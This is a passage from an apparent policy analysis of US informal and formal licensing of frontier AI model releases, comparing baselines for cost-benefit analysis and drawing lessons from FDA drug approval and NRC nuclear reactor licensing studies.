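| Mythos 5, selected US organizations | June 12 | June 26 | After the June 26 approval | At least 14 |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | July 7 | July 9 | 13 |

These durations measure different things. Anthropic's customers lost a product they were already using, while about 20 companies could use GPT-5.6 throughout its hold. The 13 days may also overstate the delay the government caused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch for June 26, but Axios reported that OpenAI had known it might need to stagger the release. On the other hand, the count leaves out the month before the preview, when OpenAI was already showing the model to officials. Much of that month probably overlapped with work the company had to do anyway.

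### An unpublished framework and a voluntary accord

The White House finished the voluntary framework in early August and chose not to publish it. Only participating companies would learn the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). On August 4, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Models that anyone can download are exempt.

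In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated September 9, advocacy groups urged the President to release the framework. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. On the second question, Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, had reported in September that the administration wanted to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models before British testers did.

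On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety practices that centers on independent audits and internal controls. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) treats it as a continuation of self-regulation. If the signatories keep their commitments, the accord moves the baseline closer to the testing-and-recall option, but it includes no power to order a withdrawal.

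By November CAISI, the reviewing body, had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### Whether this is licensing

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. It says the export controls on Anthropic are an implicit threat to every other developer, and that OpenAI's limited preview two weeks later shows the threat worked. The think tank accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but objects that the President now does so without a statute, published standards or court review.

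The scheme could also become compulsory in practice without any threat. Reddy notes in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the benchmark is classified, so a developer has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. A company also may not want to give up the commercial advantage of early access for trusted partners. Reddy thinks it unlikely, after the events of June, that developers will decline to take part and make the framework irrelevant.

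The administration denies that it approves models. "No such permission is required or granted," a White House official told Axios in July, adding that the timing and scope of releases are entirely up to the companies. The official described the tests and meetings as voluntary and cited the June 2 order.

The official is right about the formal law for GPT-5.6, since no known statute or order required OpenAI to wait. The best evidence that the process is voluntary in practice would be a leading developer that refused a request, launched on schedule and suffered no consequences. OpenAI publicly objected to the process but complied. The government did impose a license requirement on Fable 5, but only after the model was on the market, which makes it closer to a recall than to a release license.

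If developers expect to wait for officials, the wait belongs in the baseline, whether or not it legally counts as approval. An agency might still find this hard to put in writing, because OIRA, which would review the analysis, is part of the Executive Office of the President, whose official position is that no approval exists.

### Two baselines

The first baseline includes the state laws, the companies' own precautions and voluntary testing. The second adds informal holds, in which federal officials delay the release of major closed models and sometimes ask for changes. The second is probably the better forecast for the next year or two. But it depends on one administration's choices, and a licensing law could last for decades, so the first may be more realistic for later years.

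A formal license adds less delay and less protection to the second baseline because informal approval already provides some of each. The following figures are invented, except for the length of the informal hold. Suppose developers release ten covered models a year and a license would hold each for 60 days. Informal approval holds each for 16 days, the average for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Each day of delay costs $1 million per model, and a license prevents $700 million of expected harm a year. The license replaces informal approval entirely.

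| $ million a year (illustrative) | No informal approval | Informal approval prevents $100 million of harm | Informal approval prevents $300 million of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost the license adds | 600 | 440 | 440 |
| Benefit the license adds | 700 | 600 | 400 |
| Net benefit | 100 | 160 | −40 |

The license's costs and benefits are both smaller in the last two columns, but its net benefit can be higher or lower. Including informal approval in the baseline subtracts that practice's net benefit from the license's, so the license's net benefit rises if informal approval has higher costs than benefits. If the informal holds cost $160 million and prevent only $100 million of harm, a license looks better because it replaces a wasteful practice. If they prevent $300 million of harm, a license looks worse because the holds already achieve much of what it would, with about a quarter of the delay.

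It is hard to say which column is closer to the truth. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report, which suggests that withdrawing Fable 5 prevented little harm. The company had an obvious interest in that finding, and the government has not published its own evidence. The hold did lead to a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless requests. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) quotes Altman describing the discussions over GPT-5.6 as a "collaborative back and forth". This is some evidence that informal review affects models, but it doesn't show how much harm the changes averted.

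### Published criteria and a right of appeal

A formal license also has a benefit under the second baseline that it lacks under the first. Developers who now have to guess what officials want could read the criteria and plan for them. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies still did not know how to engage the government, who would review their models or which models were covered. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy with the secrecy. Their complaint is reasonable, because a large competitor that helped to shape the process knows far more about it.

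A right of appeal would protect developers against arbitrary or political decisions. Executive Order 14409 creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept a model for longer than 30 days. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. By contrast, a company that lost an ordinary licensing decision could ask a court to review the agency's reasons. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could delay one company's model while approving a rival's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. A right of appeal would make such favoritism riskier but would not rule it out.

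Some developers want formal rules for these reasons. Anthropic called for a "durable, transparent process" set out in regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. In June, it had said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process, according to Defensemirror.com's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI objected to the current process becoming the long-term default and also wanted a repeatable one.

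Nobody has measured these gains, but break-even analysis can show how large they would have to be. In the last column of the table, clearer criteria and appeals would have to be worth $40 million a year for the license to cover its costs. The gain would be smaller if the benchmark stayed classified, which might happen even under a formal license.

However, testing and recall could also offer published criteria and appeals. These benefits come from replacing informal decisions with law, so crediting them to prior approval alone would bias the comparison between the two options. The baseline delay also mostly cancels out of that comparison, provided that both options would end the informal holds. If officials would continue the holds under testing and recall but not under a license, the license would add 440 model-days of delay in the example instead of 600. If the holds continued alongside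 a license, total delay could reach 760 model-days. A licensing act would therefore need to state what happens to the Commerce Department's power over model exports.

### Existing legal authority and the pre-statute baseline

Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, examined whether the government could license AI hardware, training and release under existing laws. They concluded that it could not, and expected a complete system to need substantial new legislation, but they found laws that could support parts of one. The most promising were the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers.

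Each has limits. The Defense Production Act supports demands for information, and the Biden administration used it to make developers report on their models. Its 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, so its use now depends on what Congress has done since. Funding conditions bind only companies that want the money. Bullock and colleagues had rated further use of export controls likely, and the controls proved strong enough to take Fable 5 off the market. But a developer that could verify its users' nationality might have kept serving Americans. Courts could also resist an agency that built a full licensing system from these tools. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress for agency decisions of vast economic and political significance.

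The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) leaves open whether Congress should keep the voluntary approach or require tests before release. If Congress went further and passed a licensing act, the agency implementing it might be tempted to treat the license as part of the baseline and report that its own rule costs almost nothing.

Under Circular A-4, when a large part of a rule merely restates requirements that would take effect without it, the agency should use a pre-statute baseline, meaning the world as it would have been if Congress had not passed the law. If the agency can separate the parts where it has a choice, it may also measure those against a post-statute baseline, which takes the law as given. In a hypothetical example, an act's ban on unapproved releases costs $800 million a year, and the agency's decision to review major updates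 as well costs another $200 million. The agency would report annual costs of $1 billion against the pre-statute baseline and $200 million against the post-statute baseline.

A post-statute baseline used alone could even make the rule appear to have only benefits. If the act banned unapproved releases from a fixed date and the agency had not yet set up a way to apply, no developer could lawfully release a covered model. Against that baseline, a rule that set up an application process would appear to create the entire value of every model the agency approved.

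## What studies of drug approval found

US law has required federal permission for new drugs since 1938, and researchers have been measuring the effects since the early 1970s. Most studies weigh false stops (here, good drugs refused or delayed) against missed dangers (harmful drugs approved). They usually compare one version of the drug license with a stricter or faster one, and few compare a license with no license. They are therefore more useful to an agency designing a license for AI models than to one deciding whether to require a license or rely on testing and recall.

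### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States tests it in the laboratory and on animals, sends the FDA a plan for tests on people, and then runs clinical trials. In a randomized trial, researchers assign patients at random to get either the new drug or a placebo or existing treatment, so they can attribute a difference in health between the groups to the drug. The company submits the results to the FDA, whose staff decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use. Much of this process dates from the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. They ended automatic approval and required well-controlled studies to show that a drug works, whereas the earlier law had required evidence only of safety. They also gave the FDA power over tests on people and over advertising claims.

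Congress acted after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the US market under the old law because she thought the tests were inadequate. But that law exempted research, and the political scientist Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports that doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets under the exemption and gave them to about 20,000 patients. Ten women who took them early in pregnancy had babies with deformities. An AI license with a loose exemption for previews or research could let unlicensed models spread in the same way.

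The 1962 rules probably would not have caught thalidomide. A Cato Institute essay (2024) quotes two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who think the drug would have passed. Laboratories did not commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed the defect, and trials of the time might have been too small to detect it. Kelsey's refusal worked largely because it delayed the drug long enough for doctors in other countries to link it to birth defects. An agency that holds back an AI model before anyone else has used it will not have such evidence.

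### New drugs before and after 1962

The number of new medicines fell sharply in the 1960s. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) gives counts of new chemical entities, which are compounds that no company had sold before.

| Period | New chemical entities introduced in the US | Their share of prescription drug sales in the period's last year |
|---|---|---|
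| 1957–1961 | 233 | 20.0% |
| 1962–1966 | 93 | 8.6% |
| 1967–1971 | 76 | 5.5% |

Each new compound also became more expensive to develop. By one cited estimate, the cost rose from $1.2 million in 1962 to $11.5 million in 1972. A 1985 Cato Institute article put it at $24 million by 1976, with development times up from a couple of years to most of a decade.

The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 how much of the decline the amendments had caused and what it was worth. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he fitted an equation that predicted the number of new drugs from earlier demand, such as the number of prescriptions. He then used it to forecast how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the amendments. The actual number was lower, and he attributed the whole gap to the amendments.

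To value the change, Peltzman looked at what doctors prescribed. If companies had been fooling doctors into prescribing useless drugs before 1962, demand for a new drug should have dropped as doctors learned it didn't work. He found that demand four years after launch was about the same as at the start, and concluded that the law had little waste to prevent. According to Seidman's summary, Peltzman estimated that the amendments saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs. He also estimated that they cost consumers $300 million to $400 million a year by reducing the flow of drugs and information, and $50 million by weakening competition, for a net loss of $250 million to $350 million a year in the dollars of the time.

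That total leaves out safety, which Peltzman treated separately and more tentatively. He thought the amendments had so far neither made drugs much safer nor delayed any extraordinary advance. But he suspected that Americans would be better off with faster access to major new drugs and a higher risk of another drug disaster like thalidomide.

The weakest part of the study is the forecast, which serves as the baseline would in a Circular A-4 analysis. As Grabowski and colleagues point out, Peltzman's equation contains nothing about the supply side of drug research, so the gap between the forecast and the actual results includes the effects of whatever else changed after 1962. Scientists may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Advances in toxicology may have led companies to run longer and more expensive tests anyway, if only to avoid lawsuits. Thalidomide frightened doctors and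 companies, and the economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate subcommittee that companies would have tried fewer adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". If Congress passed an AI licensing law after a disaster, analysts would also struggle to separate the law's effects from the disaster's, because developers and their customers would probably become more careful even without the law.

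There is little evidence for the FDA's initial reply that only unimportant drugs had disappeared. Most academic lists of important drugs also show a decline, and in the expert ratings Peltzman used, ineffective drugs made up less than 10% of new compounds both before and after 1962. Senator Gaylord Nelson, whose subcommittee questioned Peltzman in 1973, objected more persuasively that sales are not a good measure of a drug's value because doctors often prescribe badly. If he was right, doctors could have kept prescribing a useless drug for years without Peltzman's method detecting the waste.

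### The drug lag

Comparisons with other countries reduce the need to guess what would have happened at home under different rules. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, listed the drugs that became available in the United States and Britain from 1962 to 1971 and found that the United States lagged well behind. He then reviewed the medical evidence on most of these drugs and surveyed doctors in both countries. The British doctors considered the drugs important, while most of the Americans had not heard of them. Britain's faster introduction of drugs had caused few extra adverse reactions, and Wardell concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution.

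FDA officials told Nelson's subcommittee that they knew of no significant foreign drug, "known to be safe and effective", for which Americans lacked an alternative. Seidman calls this close to a tautology, since the FDA would count a drug as known to be safe and effective only if the evidence was good enough for approval. One of the missing drugs was practolol, a heart drug with fewer side effects on the heart and lungs than the comparable drug sold in the United States. Its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s after it had damaged some patients' eyes, blinding a few. This does not cancel the benefits of the other drugs, but it suggests that a tally taken in 1971 was too early to include all the harm.

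Part of the lag had little to do with the law. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and staff blamed one official who could block approvals and who believed the market already had enough drugs. Managers then started to remove the bottlenecks. By 1974 Wardell was telling the Senate that the agency had improved markedly, and the head of its Bureau of Drugs retracted the earlier denials of a lag. Using the delays of 1968 to 1972 to estimate the burden of drug licensing would therefore have attributed to the law some delays that came from one official's opinions.

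Comparing the United States with Britain also helps test Peltzman's forecast, because a shortage of new discoveries should have affected both countries. FDA Commissioner Alexander Schmidt pointed out that the number of new drugs was also falling in England, France and Germany, so the amendments probably did not cause the whole American decline, though they seem to have caused some of it. Grabowski and Vernon conclude in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that regulation was a major factor in the higher costs and risks of developing drugs, and that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies.

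The critics disagreed about the remedy. Peltzman wanted to repeal the amendments. Wardell wanted to keep a regulator but have it rely less on a single yes-or-no decision and more on monitoring after release, which is closer to testing and recall.

### Faster reviews, Vioxx and deadlines

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 changed the speed of review but left the legal standard much as it was. Companies pay fees toward the cost of reviews, and the FDA aims to decide most applications within six to ten months. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides.

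Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used data on sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate the act's effects. They found that producers gained $7 billion to $11 billion and consumers $7 billion to $20 billion, together equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They also estimated that the drugs submitted under the act and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused a loss of at most about 56,000 life-years. They called this an extreme upper bound because they had attributed all the withdrawals to the act and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

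On these numbers, faster review was clearly worth it. But the life-years gained were converted from dollars. They match the total dollar gain, including company profits, divided by $100,000 per life-year. The consumers' share alone comes to 70,000 to 200,000 life-years.

More seriously, the figure for harm may be far too low. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until 2004, when it withdrew the drug for raising the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues attributed 1,349 deaths to Vioxx, using reports to the FDA from patients, doctors and companies. Many people never report a side effect, especially one as common as a heart attack, so such reports can miss most of the harm. A 2005 study in *The Lancet* instead compared the medical records of Californians who took Vioxx with those of people on other painkillers. It implied 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease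 in the United States, and about 44% of such cases were fatal. At 16.2 years lost per death, the average that Philipson and colleagues used, this one drug led to the loss of 627,000 to 998,000 life-years.

An FDA official dismissed such estimates as the output of a mathematical model and not real deaths. They do depend on extrapolation from one group of patients, but so does any estimate of harm that nobody recorded at the time. It is less clear how many of the deaths resulted from faster review, since a slower FDA might have approved Vioxx anyway. Suppose it had done so a year later, Merck had still withdrawn the drug in 2004, and the harm was spread evenly over about five years. The faster schedule would then account for a fifth of the total, or roughly 125,000 to 200,000 life-years. This rough calculation is enough to put the net benefit of the act in doubt. The harm from a single widely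 used product can outweigh the benefits of years of good decisions, which is a reason not to judge a licensing agency by its average decision.

Deadlines may also affect the quality of review. Daniel Carpenter, a co-author of *An FDA for AI?*, tested this in 2008 with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn. They found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline than among drugs it had approved at other times. Carpenter later admitted to mistakes in the data but stood by the conclusion. In his revised figures for 1993 to 2005, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm*, 15% of the 88 drugs approved close to a deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few cases could change the result.

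The finding also has two possible explanations. Reviewers who are short of time may overlook warning signs or give the company the benefit of the doubt. Or the difficult applications may take longest and pile up at the deadline, in which case the same drugs would have caused trouble under any schedule. Carpenter published a larger analysis with other colleagues in 2012. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli object in *Time Enough for Safety* that it leaves out obvious confounding variables (other differences between the drugs that could explain the result) and that its data contain several clear errors. The evidence justifies some concern about rushed approvals but is too weak to estimate the cost of a deadline.

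### How often the FDA should be wrong

For a trial of a given size, the FDA can reduce missed dangers only by accepting more false stops. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass a trial, whatever disease it treats. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, replaced this convention with a calculation. They assumed that a new drug is equally likely to work or to be useless with harmful side effects, and chose the trial that minimizes expected harm:

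½ · *c*₁ · (*N* · *α* + *n*) + ½ · *c*₂ · *N* · (*β* + *γ* · *n*)

The first half is the harm if the drug is useless. *N* is the number of patients the decision affects, *α* is the chance of approving a useless drug, *n* is the number of people who take the drug in the trial, and *c*₁ is the harm side effects do to each person. The second half is the harm if the drug works. *β* is the chance of rejecting a drug that works, *c*₂ is the harm the disease does to each untreated person, and *γ* reflects the delay that each extra trial participant causes for everyone else.

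They used national statistics on disease to measure harm on a scale from 0 (perfect health) to 1 (death). Side effects scored 0.07 for every drug.

| Disease | Severity (*c*₂) | Best chance of approving a useless drug (*α*) | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
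| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The best standard was looser than 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases studied and stricter for the other five. The final version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives a standard of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

Let *p* be the chance, after the trial, that the drug is useless. Approval does less expected harm than refusal if *p* · *c*₁ is smaller than (1 − *p*) · *c*₂, which is true when *p* is below *c*₂/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). For pancreatic cancer the limit is 91%, so the agency should approve even a drug that is 90% likely to be useless, because the patients have so little to lose. For prostate cancer the limit is 42%.

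These results assume even odds that a new drug works. If most new drugs are useless, the best error rate is lower. The single score for side effects is also a poor guide to a drug like thalidomide. The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials, and a useless drug would pass two independent trials at 2.5% only once in 1,600 times, so the agency may be stricter than the comparison implies.

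The model also leaves out how companies respond to the standard. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) addresses this by treating a trial as a bet that costs a company about $200 million. A company that privately expects its drug to fail may still run the trial if approval would be valuable enough. At a 2.5% chance of success, a company that cares only about the average result would run the trial whenever approval was worth more than $8 billion. A loose standard for a very profitable drug therefore attracts bad candidates, and the paper suggests that the FDA might relax the standard for less profitable drugs.

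### Who gets the blame

If patients die from a drug that the FDA approved, their families, journalists and Congress can find out who approved it. But when a good drug arrives two years late, usually nobody knows which of the patients who died it would have saved, and their families have no reason to suspect the FDA. An official who wants to avoid trouble will therefore approve drugs too slowly. Commissioner Schmidt complained in the 1970s that Congress had held so many hearings criticizing new approvals that his staff had not tried to count them, and that they could not find any hearing in the FDA's history on a failure to approve a drug.

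Companies also press officials to approve drugs and are in constant contact with reviewers. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader told Senator Edward Kennedy that the industry's pressure was a thousand times greater than that of consumer groups. Victims of delay can sometimes organize too. In the 1980s, people with AIDS knew they were dying while experimental drugs awaited approval, and their protests helped push the FDA toward faster access. Still, most victims of delay cannot be individually identified, and Montazerhodjat and Lo found the 2.5% standard too strict for most of the diseases they examined, which fits a bias toward caution.

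An AI regulator would probably get more blame for a disaster than for lost productivity. But AI developers are few and rich, and they know what a delay costs them, so the pressure on the regulator could be more balanced than it was at the FDA in the 1970s.

### Evidence that a market would not produce

Defenders of drug licensing argue that it produces knowledge, a benefit that Peltzman's totals mostly leave out. Before approval, a company has to find out whether its drug works, using methods that outsiders can check. Seidman explains why an unregulated market would supply too little of this knowledge. Patients leave the choice of drug to their doctors, who don't pay for the drugs or suffer the side effects and cannot learn much from the few patients they see. Doctors rely on the manufacturer, which has good reason to provide plenty of information but less reason to make it complete. In Latin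 America, where rules were looser, companies made broader claims for their drugs than in the United States and disclosed fewer of the hazards.

Peltzman instead blamed the fall in demand for new drugs after 1962 on the limits on advertising, which he thought deprived doctors of useful information. That is plausible only if the earlier advertising claims were mostly true. The 1962 amendments led the FDA to re-examine drugs that it had approved for safety alone. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products (31%) ineffective, including some that doctors had prescribed for decades without discovering that they didn't work. This share is much larger than the 10% in Peltzman's data, partly because the review covered many combinations and rival versions of older compounds as well as new compounds.

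An incremental analysis needs to estimate how much of this knowledge comes from the duty to test and how much from the ban on sales before approval. A law could require the trials and let companies sell the drug in the meantime, but a company that is already selling has less reason to hurry. The FDA approves some drugs early on condition that the company later confirms the benefit, and many of these follow-up trials have run late. In 2022 Congress let the agency require that such a trial be under way before approval. The ban on sales therefore has some value as leverage. It would add less for frontier AI if the alternative is testing and recall, since that option also requires the tests before release.

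### What carries over to AI

The two-error framework applies to any license. If a missed danger would do 100 times as much harm as a false stop, an agency minimizing expected harm should approve an AI model only when the chance that it is dangerous is below about 1%. The same formula gave a threshold of 91% for pancreatic cancer, so the right amount of caution depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two harms. The lesson about incentives also applies, perhaps more strongly, because a drug company risks a large sum on each trial, while an AI developer may be able to adjust a model and resubmit it cheaply. If a dangerous model had a 5% chance of passing each time and the attempts were independent, it would have a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

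An AI licensing agency would face a similar choice about deadlines. Without a deadline, a single slow official can hold up a whole class of products, as happened with heart drugs, but a deadline may rush decisions on the hardest cases. A deadline that the agency can extend for a stated reason would be a sensible compromise, especially if the agency records when and why it grants each extension. Researchers could then check whether approvals made close to the deadline turn out worse, and whether those cases were harder to begin with.

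Much of the method does not transfer to AI licensing. The FDA can use statistical theory to calculate how often a useless drug will pass a randomized trial. An AI regulator could not learn its error rate in the same way, because nobody can give a new model to some randomly chosen countries and withhold it from others to see which suffer more cyberattacks.

The harm from a drug also falls mainly on the people who take it. A patient with pancreatic cancer can reasonably accept a large risk because she is also the one who might benefit. But a hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. Peltzman valued drugs by what buyers paid for them, as did Philipson and colleagues. For AI, that method would count the users' gains but miss most of the harm to outsiders.

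Drug researchers can compare hundreds of products that went through much the same process. Carpenter's revised figures cover 314 drugs, and even those figures are open to dispute. At ten covered models a year, an AI licensing agency would need about 31 years to review that many, and the early models would have little in common with the later ones.

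## What studies of nuclear licensing found

Nuclear power resembles frontier AI more closely than drugs do in two respects. Regulators license reactors to prevent a rare disaster that would mostly harm outsiders, and a company spends heavily on a reactor before it can sell anything. But researchers have only a few hundred reactors to study, and most studies measure construction costs. Those costs depend on interest rates, management and demand as well as safety regulation, and the requirement to wait for approval is only one part of that regulation.

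### Two approvals, then one

For decades, a US power company needed two approvals for a reactor. The regulator (since 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC) first granted a construction permit based on a preliminary design. When the plant was nearly complete, the regulator examined the final design before granting an operating license. The training-and-release license for AI has the same two-step structure.

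The rules could change between the two approvals. Pielke recounts in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that a 1971 court decision over the Calvert Cliffs plant led to new requirements for 88 reactors that were already between permit application and operating license. A company could also finish a plant and never run it commercially. Shoreham, on Long Island, received its full operating license in 1989 after years of dispute over evacuation plans, but its owner had already agreed with New York State to close it.

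In 1989 the NRC added a second licensing route. Under it, as Csereklyei, Thurner and colleagues (2016) explain in *The effect of economic growth, oil prices*, a reactor vendor can get a standard design certified, and a power company can get early approval of a site and then a combined license to build and operate. The company must still show that the finished plant matches what the NRC approved, but most of the argument about safety happens before construction.

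The NRC also limits its own power to impose new requirements, or "backfits", on existing plants. Under its guidelines, a safety improvement must substantially increase overall protection, and that increase must justify the cost (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2004). The licensing system therefore contains an incremental cost-benefit test, with a large exception for changes that the NRC considers necessary for adequate protection.

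Such a test also covers only one requirement or a small group at a time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Draft Revision of NUREG/BR-0058, Revision 4* states that the agency's actions "rarely meet" the thresholds of Circular A-4. Fifty requirements that each cost $20 million a year would together cost $1 billion, yet none would reach the $100 million threshold alone.

### Why American reactors became so expensive

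According to *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013), the inflation-adjusted construction cost per unit of capacity in the United States rose almost 14-fold between Turkey Point 3, completed in 1972, and Shoreham, while in France it slightly more than doubled between 1980 and 2000. Both countries licensed their reactors, so the requirement for a license cannot explain the difference. Costs also varied widely under a single regulator. Among US reactors completed in 1986, Hope Creek cost about three times as much per unit of capacity as Catawba 2.

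In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) calculated each of 61 cost categories' share of the increase in the cost of building a standard Westinghouse plant in the United States from 1976 to 1987. The basic reactor design did not change over that period. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase.

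The 72% describes what companies paid for, so it doesn't measure how much of the cost regulation caused. The government database behind the figures lists several possible reasons for the spending: the rapid arrival of new safety rules, plant redesigns during construction, work that had to be redone, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. Bad planning could have caused some of the same expenses without any new rules.

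The same study gives better evidence about causes in its analysis of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material inside during an accident. The direct cost of this building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Eash-Gates and colleagues modeled the cost from the amount of material, its price, wages and the speed of work. They then used patents, engineering papers and their own judgment to assign each change to a cause. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety-related interference with construction, such as inspections and quality checks that slowed the crews.

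The 30% share could be too low for the containment building, because safety was also one reason for design changes that the study counts as research and development. A newer Westinghouse design cools itself without pumps in an emergency, but its steel shell is five times as thick. The 30% also may not apply to the rest of the plant, because the direct cost of the containment building was only 3% to 4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987. Even without a system of prior approval, an inspector could enforce a standard by making a crew redo a concrete wall. The cost of the license alone is therefore smaller than the cost of regulation, and the study does not estimate it.

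Poor management was clearly part of the problem. Interviews with construction workers found that they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked materials or tools, worked in overcrowded areas, or waited for other crews. Dams, which don't have a nuclear safety regulator, also tend to run far over budget. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues report in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors* that the average overrun was 117% for reactors and 71% for hydroelectric dams, compared with 8% for wind farms. Large projects built on site seem prone to overruns whoever regulates them.

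### The international comparison and its critics

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors built worldwide. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, the Breakthrough Institute's summary of their 2016 paper, calls the United States an outlier and concludes that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Costs fell steadily in South Korea, where a single company designs, builds and runs the plants. Even in the United States, the St. Lucie 2 reactor took only six years to build, although the Three Mile Island accident happened during its construction.

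Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) criticized the paper in a reply in the same journal. They pointed out that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs fell in the modern era, and that its figures came from the nuclear utility without an independent audit. The French figures leave out €10 billion of engineering, labor and pre-operating costs. Early falls in cost elsewhere came from small demonstration reactors and a group of fixed-price plants, which are a poor guide to the costs of the large plants of the 1970s. Koomey and colleagues also objected that nobody could check the data. The Breakthrough Institute now offers the data for download, but this does not replace an independent audit of the South Korean figures.

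These objections seriously weaken the claim that costs have no inherent tendency to rise, but they weaken the claim that the American increase was unusual less. Adding the missing €10 billion raises the French total by about 14%, which is small compared with the gap between a doubling and a 14-fold increase.

The critics' other main objection, which matters more for licensing, is that Lovering and her co-authors used "overnight" costs. These leave out interest, as if a company could build the plant in one night. Gilbert and colleagues note that interest averaged 46% of the upfront cost of a US reactor. If a finished plant cost $5 billion and its owner pays 8% a year for capital, each year of waiting for an operating license adds $400 million in financing costs, almost none of which would appear in an overnight cost. Studies that use overnight costs therefore leave out much of the harm done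 by slow licensing.

### Delay, demand and standard designs

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel tried to separate the causes of delay with data on 128 construction projects in France and the United States. They estimated two equations together because cost and construction time affect each other. A delay costs money, and a company can also spend more to finish sooner. They used expected growth in electricity demand to isolate changes in construction time, assuming that it affects how quickly a company wants to finish but has no direct effect on cost.

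Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that US reactors took about 31% longer to build after Three Mile Island, while French reactors showed no significant change. In their model, a 1% increase in construction time raises cost by about 1.1% or 1.9%, depending on the version. These estimates imply that the delay after the accident raised US costs by roughly a third to two-thirds. They attribute the delay to closer monitoring by regulators, but their variable for the accident could also reflect other changes in the United States around 1979, including a steep rise in interest rates.

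Weak demand had a large effect too. In the same model, a 10% fall in expected demand growth, for example from 4% to 3.6% a year, is associated with about 14% more construction time. Csereklyei and colleagues also concluded that companies build faster when they expect to need the power, based on 709 reactors started worldwide between 1951 and 2013. They estimated how various conditions change the chance that an unfinished reactor connects to the grid in a given month. Faster economic growth and higher oil prices sped up construction. Neither Three Mile Island nor Chernobyl had a statistically significant effect, which differs from the first study's finding.

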